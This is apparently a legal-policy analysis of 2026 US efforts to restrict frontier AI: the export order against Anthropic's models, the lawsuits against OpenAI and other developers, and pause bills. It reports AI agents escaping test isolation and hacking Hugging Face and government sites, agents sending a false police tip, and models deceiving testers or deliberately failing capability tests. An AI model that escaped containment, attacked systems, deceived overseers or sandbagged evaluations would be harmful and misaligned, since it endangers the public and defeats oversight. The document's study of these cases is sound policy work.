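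American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice. An internet address may show which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. Many requests also come from software that businesses have connected to the model, so Anthropic may not know which employee made a request. A company with only American staff could therefore lose a tool it had built on Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the order did not require it to stop training new ones.

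### The return

The government first restored some access to Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give the model to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes Anthropic as saying that these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. This order makes sense if the main worry was who had access, since officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

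The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The legal restriction had lasted 18 days.

### A licence requirement imposed by letter

The mechanism has four parts:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses.
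2. The department normally does this by publishing a rule. But its Bureau of Industry and Security can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment.
3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
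4. An export without the required licence is an offence.

The Bureau had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that those letters applied to specific customers, while the one to Anthropic applied to every foreigner in the world.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern, but a rule about particular countries does not obviously justify cutting off a German hospital or a Canadian programmer. The second is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national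 security. This provision fits a temporary halt better. An expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used it before.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 abroad, it would plausibly be exporting technology, but the model's users receive only its answers. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to software in this way was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

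The government could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not apply to compiled code, even though engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of remote access because the user receives the answer. But most answers contain no such information, and the letter restricted the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could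 not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

Export controls would be still less useful against an open-weight model after its release, because the regulations generally exempt technology that is already public.

### What the government had to show

The military-intelligence rule requires an "unacceptable risk", and the Commerce Department decides for itself whether one exists. The letter gave no details of the risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. The FDA, by contrast, must give written reasons for a clinical hold.

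Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, did the technical assessment. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler said they did not have to approve a letter like this one.

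Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. Afterwards, the burden of proof was in practice on the company, because it had to satisfy the same department that had suspended its models and had no written account of what it needed to disprove.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department about the restriction on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requested the technical evaluations and asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction.

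Officials gave several answers to that last question. One told Axios on the first day that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. The letter of 26 June instead cited "appropriate safeguards". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that the two sides had worked "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Another developer could not tell from these answers whether it would have to fix its model, wait for the government to strengthen its own systems or make promises about future releases.

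### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the government imposed the controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting this quickly, which is that if foreign users might gain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

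Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

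The published evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak, although much of it comes from Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought that Amazon's staff had made requests that defenders normally make. The government also left comparable models on the market. If those models could do the same things, suspending Fable removed little danger and took a useful tool away from network defenders. Officials never publicly identified anything that Fable could do and the others could not. They may have had better evidence that they kept secret, but outsiders cannot give that possibility much weight.

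CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, goes too far when it criticizes the order on the grounds that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable before launch. According to Anthropic's statement, the government helped test the safeguards, which is not the same as approving the release. Even formal approval should not prevent a halt if someone later finds a serious fault.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that loose controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones encourage foreign buyers to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent. Anthropic likewise expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A halt that lasted until a model was impossible to jailbreak might therefore never end.

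### What a court could have reviewed

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the lawsuit largely moot.

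The suit faced a serious obstacle because the 2018 export statute exempts export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually lets American courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that, under an earlier statute with a similar exemption, judges could still hear claims that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Legion could therefore have argued that remote access is not an export, but it would have had much more trouble arguing that the evidence about the jailbreak was weak.

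Anthropic was already in court with the government over another security measure. It had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different procedures for court challenges, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

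In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during an armed conflict.

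The two courts considered similar factors, including irreparable harm and the public interest, and reached opposite results. Lin could judge the government's motives largely from officials' public statements. To rule as Lin did, the appeals court would have had to interfere with military purchasing before it had fully examined the case. A challenge to the export order would have resembled the second case more, because a judge would have had to question a secret assessment of a cyber threat, though evidence of retaliation could have changed that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, although Lutnick had signed it.

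The injunction came about a month after the designation, whereas the export halt ended in less than three weeks. A developer in Anthropic's position may therefore get its model back sooner by negotiating than by suing, even if it has a good legal case. If it negotiates, the government may never have to defend its legal theory.

### Executive Order 14409 and the next release

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* summarises the procedure. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

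The executive order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. This clause limits what officials can do under that section, but not their existing powers under other laws. The government could therefore disclaim pre-release licensing and still demand an export licence three days after a launch.

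OpenAI soon accepted limits without a public order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary procedure.

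That threat makes the review less voluntary than the executive order suggests. Cooperating doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid suspension, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before its launch. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

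## September to November 2026: suits asking courts to stop the development of new models

The export order of June 2026 withdrew two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. That autumn, state officials and nonprofit groups asked American state courts to restrict development itself. They relied on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms the health, safety or property of a whole community. Much of their evidence came from the AI companies.

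### The attack on Hugging Face

The requests to restrict development all came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Florida, California and a group of nonprofits cite the attack as evidence. According to a letter that several states sent to OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally keep its models from hacking and was relying on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The states wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed the isolation and that an agent escaped through a software flaw.

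The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

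OpenAI does not deny that it lost control. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and promising more isolated test environments and faster intervention. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told California it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

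This is much better evidence than the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider had, because the failure has already happened. Further break-ins are likely if OpenAI keeps testing in the same way, but this is weak evidence that a future model will kill people. Money can also repair much of the harm so far, although it cannot make leaked data private again.

### Florida's motion

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) began the state's case on 1 June, before the attack, and named five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge there found that she had no jurisdiction and sent it back, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To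 State Court* (2026).

On 28 September Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he wants OpenAI to stop developing any AI model without independent guardrails and a third party's approval while the case continues. He also wants it to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop describing the product as safe. The state argues in its motion that Florida's consumer protection statute requires it to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win. On that reading, it does not have to prove irreparable harm.

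The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists an attack on the programmers' service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. The motion also quotes OpenAI's leaders, who the state says "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

Florida's main difficulty is that its June complaint is about a different danger. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the nuisance claim concerns the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida. If Florida proves that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot, a judge can stop the misleading statements and perhaps restrict sales to children. That proof would less clearly justify halting work on an unreleased model. The ICJ refused Guinea-Bissau's request in 1990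 because of a similar mismatch between the request and the underlying case. Florida could reduce the problem by amending its complaint to cover how OpenAI develops and tests models.

The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Eight more states

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, mainly because the chatbot allegedly encourages delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves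 or others.

Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A chatbot giving a teenager terrible advice is strong evidence for restricting that chatbot, but weak evidence for restricting self-improving models. The order could also become a permanent ban, because there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values.

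### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes a single claim under a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

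- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in general;
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against building or deploying systems "more capable" than each company's most advanced current models. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously. Existing chatbots would stay available, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide.

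The complaint opens with the Hugging Face incident and four others. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library and, separately, got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and, in another incident, bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. None of the five incidents involved Google, Meta or SpaceX, so the plaintiffs need other evidence against those companies. A judge blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium over a similar gap in the evidence.

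### California's narrower claim

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court for unfair competition and public nuisance. He called the July attack foreseeable and blamed it on a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He is seeking an injunction, abatement of the nuisance and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, among other remedies. He challenges how OpenAI develops and tests models, but did not announce a request for a general freeze.

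| Suit | Defendants | Legal basis | Limit sought on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June (motion of 28 September) | OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | No new models without a third party's approval |
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless aligned with human values |
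| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Five developers | Unfair competition, based on public nuisance | Nothing more capable than current models |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | An end to unsafe development and testing |

No court is known to have granted or refused any of these limits by early December 2026.

### What the executives' warnings prove

Courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for a party's own statements when the other side uses them. A plaintiff can therefore normally quote a chief executive against the company he runs. The exception does not cover using one company's statements against another, so what Anthropic's chief executive says about AI is not an admission by Google.

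The statements also differ greatly in value as evidence. The nonprofits quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that great companies would be created in the meantime. He said this in the year OpenAI was founded, and it is no evidence about any 2026 model. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate is high enough to matter, but it has no date and covers the whole future of AI, so a judge cannot tell from it how much a freeze on Anthropic's next model would reduce the risk.

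Florida has better quotations because they are recent and concern OpenAI's current work. In September Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to make that risk acceptable. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control.

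Christiano's statement comes close to the legal test because it covers irreparability, imminence and the failure of the company's precautions. But it is an opinion, and "meaningful" could mean 2 percent or 20 percent. Florida could question him under oath about his reasons and what he has seen inside OpenAI, and his answers might be stronger evidence than the quotation. OpenAI could reply that its leaders were arguing for government policy and never said that the next training run would probably cause a disaster.

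If courts treat such public warnings as grounds for an injunction, a company's lawyers will advise its executives to stop giving them and its engineers to write less about accidents. Judges can reduce this problem by giving more weight to documents a company must produce anyway, such as test results and the incident reports that California law requires.

### Who may sue

Attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection statutes without having suffered an injury. The nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must have lost money or property to bring a claim under California's unfair competition law, a requirement since 2004.

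The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers of AI. That argument would be weak in a federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. California's courts have their own rules on standing, and in 2023 the state's highest court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. Spending on the lawsuit itself does not count towards standing.

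The nonprofits have a realistic chance of establishing standing if they can document that they diverted staff from other work. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, might show that its staff dropped a project so they could help families affected by AI tools. It would be harder to show harm from the models the plaintiffs want to stop, because those models do not exist yet.

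### Whether building a model can be a nuisance

A public nuisance in California must be a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

The plaintiffs can point out that courts have used public nuisance against new dangers for centuries, because legislatures cannot list every harmful activity in advance. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and upheld an order that they pay to remove it from older houses. Agents that break into computers around the world also affect a considerable number of people.

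The companies can reply that the paint makers had promoted a product they knew to be poisonous, whereas a model that has not been trained has not harmed anyone. Some courts have also become wary of nuisance claims. Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021, partly because it did not want judges to take over regulating a whole industry. California's courts can similarly decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies would add that California already considered a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and left it out of SB 53.

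Bonta has avoided much of this by arguing only that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI would struggle to show that testing hacking agents in an environment that leaks has any great public benefit. The nonprofits have to argue that the harm outweighs the value of all progress beyond today's models, which may include new medicines and better defences against hackers.

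### Likely harm and the cost of stopping

California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The strict federal test from *Winter* does not bind state courts applying state law. If a government sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. Bonta could rely on the presumption if he asked for an order before trial, but the nonprofits could not.

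The plaintiffs' best argument on timing is that a judge who waits for proof may act too late. A company can start using a model internally as soon as it is trained, and the Hugging Face attack came from inside a development programme. The companies' best answer is that the proposed freeze would let OpenAI keep testing its current models, which can already hack, so an agent running on one of them could still escape. An order to isolate test environments properly, monitor the agents and report escapes would prevent more of the harm that has been proved and burden the companies much less.

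That answer is weaker when only a stronger model could cause the catastrophe. Limiting capability makes sense in that case, but the plaintiffs' evidence for the danger is mostly forecasts.

A freeze would be very expensive. The Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Investors valued those companies partly on models the companies have not yet built. Employees, users and others with no part in the dispute would bear some of the loss. But a company's high value is a poor reason to let it risk other people's safety, and a judge should give that value less weight than the benefits that only new models would provide.

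To get a preliminary injunction, the nonprofits would also normally have to provide security for the developers' losses, and they could hardly afford to cover even a small fraction of those losses. The state is exempt from this requirement.

### Free speech

The companies may argue that the First Amendment protects model development. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment covers computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. An order that forbids code before anyone has written it would then look like a prior restraint, like the order in the *Progressive* case.

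The argument is weaker for training than for publication. A training run communicates nothing to the public while it is under way, and the states object to what the finished system can do, not to any opinion it may express. The same appeal court accepted that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than the ideas it conveys. Judges are also unsure whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that a companion chatbot's answers were speech. The case concerned a teenager who killed himself after using the chatbot.

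Florida's motion also asks the court to stop ChatGPT from using human-like, first-person language. This request is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it restricts words. The request about safety claims is easier to defend because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

An order against publishing a model's weights, or research on how to train one, would be the hardest to justify. The nonprofits have mostly avoided this problem by seeking orders against building and deploying systems.

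### Orders that reach beyond one state

OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware notes that the Florida provision behind the motion allows an injunction "effective throughout the state" and doubts that it would have force elsewhere. If the judge agrees, OpenAI could continue training in other states.

Florida could ask that OpenAI not offer Floridians any model developed without independent approval, which is more clearly within the state's power. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A condition on sales would not stop a training run, but it might persuade a company to accept outside review rather than lose a market of more than 20 million people.

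The California courts are in a better position, because four of the five developers have their headquarters in the state. A judge can order a local company to stop an activity wherever it takes place. The order still would not bind developers who are not parties, including those in China, and they could continue their work. The nonprofits might answer that the five include most of the leading laboratories, so a freeze would at least slow the development of the most advanced models.

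The federal government may also intervene. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes a December 2025 executive order that calls for one "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot override state law by itself, and Congress had not passed such a standard when these suits began.

### What "more capable" means, and who would check

An injunction has to be clear enough that the company knows what would put it in contempt. "More capable" is not clear enough on its own. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the one it replaces. The same model can also do much more when engineers give it better tools, more time or other agents to work with, so a company could make its system more capable without training anything.

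A judge could instead use a measurable limit, such as a compute threshold or a maximum score on agreed tests of hacking and biological knowledge. But developers can find ways to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, and models have sometimes failed capability tests deliberately. Banning all further training would avoid the problem of definition but would also stop the company from correcting faults in its existing models.

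Florida's wording is easier to enforce, because a court can check whether a third party has approved a model. The harder questions are who the third party should be and what standard it should apply. Approval may mean little if OpenAI picks and pays the reviewer, but if the reviewer can refuse for any reason, a private body would control the company's future.

Supervision is possible in principle. The 2002 federal court judgment in the US government's competition case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts, who could inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. A similar committee could examine training logs and processor use at an AI developer. But the Microsoft committee began work after years of litigation and a negotiated settlement, and it monitored business practices that changed slowly. Five hostile companies with models in training would be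 much harder to supervise, and the judge would need the experts from the first day.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice while these disputes were developing. In August it announced a two-week suspension of part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. On 25 September it reported a wider pause after an agent in training got around the controls on internet access and reached a public chatbot. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The report came three days before Florida's motion, so the motion did not cause the pause.

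OpenAI can use the pause to argue that there is nothing urgent to stop. An injunction is meant only to prevent future harm, so a judge may refuse one if the conduct has ended and is unlikely to resume. Under the usual American rule, however, a defendant cannot defeat a case merely by stopping, because it could start again once the court dismissed the suit. OpenAI has said that it intends to resume, though "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". The pause therefore weakens the case for an immediate order but does not remove the need for one later.

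The plaintiffs can use the same pause to show that a halt is feasible. Evidence rules in Florida and California generally bar plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, since companies might otherwise be afraid to take precautions. The rules allow this evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. OpenAI has stopped training twice in three months, so it would find it hard to argue that it cannot stop.

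OpenAI could still argue that a court order would harm it far more than its own pause. It chose when to pause and can resume as soon as it has a solution, whereas an injunction might last until a trial years away while competitors kept working. OpenAI's spokesperson made a related point in reply to Florida, asking for rules that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

OpenAI and Florida differ mainly over who decides when training may resume. A judge could narrow that difference without ordering a freeze by accepting an enforceable promise like the one X gave the Irish High Court. OpenAI might promise to give the state a month's notice before resuming and to let independent experts test the new safeguards. Florida could then return to court before training resumed, and OpenAI could keep working on repairs.

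Companies that agree to pause together risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. A good motive is not always a defence. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer that wants to slow down but fears acting alone may therefore benefit from losing a case like the nonprofits', because five companies that each obey a court order have not made an agreement with one another.

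## 2025 to 2026: proposed statutes and treaties for a general pause

Florida and the nonprofits have to persuade judges to find a limit on AI development in laws written for other purposes. A legislature can write the limit itself and apply it to every developer in the country, and governments can extend it to other countries by treaty. By early December 2026, no government had adopted a general pause on advanced AI by statute or treaty, but there were detailed drafts of both.

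### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in Congress on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary halt.

The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included AI that matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would argue that existing models already meet that earlier description, so the later wording is safer for AI companies.

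The temporary halt would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Work on these systems would have to stop immediately. The halt would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

Developers would then need a federal charter, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would therefore create the licence that American AI regulators now lack. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

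Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its charter. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the company could also have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

A law with penalties like these must define the offence clearly, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand. An engineer can calculate whether a training run will pass 10²⁵ operations, but it is much harder to determine when a model exceeds human performance in "most domains", because there is no agreed list of domains or human baseline.

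### Which training runs the pause would cover

Engineers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

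Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the chatbot that Italy banned, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The pause would have stopped Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, although the two performed about equally well on many tests.

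One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would reach it in about three days.

### What a fixed compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and the pause would no longer cover it.

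A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the large model's abilities using little compute. Total training compute also leaves out improvements made after training, such as better tools.

The bill partly makes up for this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. This test is based on what a model can do, which is closer to the actual danger, but it may cover too much. A strict reading could ban products that Casar says he wants to leave alone ("No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT"), because existing models have deceived their testers in experiments.

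Many models already in use were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and their developers regularly fine-tune them to correct faults. If fine-tuning counts as developing advanced AI, the pause would also stop safety repairs. The law would need an exception for repairs, and someone would have to check that developers were not using it to add new capabilities.

### How the pause would end

Because the exit condition depends on the government, a company could make its model as safe as possible and still have to wait for officials to hire staff and write rules. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the Senate took three years to confirm a director, partly because opponents wanted to change the agency first. A president could prolong the AI pause by filling posts slowly, or end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and adopting weak rules.

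In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill with an even stricter exit condition, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the text as keeping the moratorium in place until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates it." Like any law without an end date, the moratorium would be permanent unless Congress repealed it.

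### The AI Kill Switch Act

A narrower bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let officials stop individual systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a powerful model would have to be able to shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after finding that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred outside structured testing:

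- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The last trigger is very broad, and might cover an agent that harmlessly misunderstood its task. But the bill would not have authorised the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, because a jailbreak that might help a hacker is not one of the listed triggers. The exclusion for testing is also open to dispute. OpenAI could say that its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the government could reply that the bill defines such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

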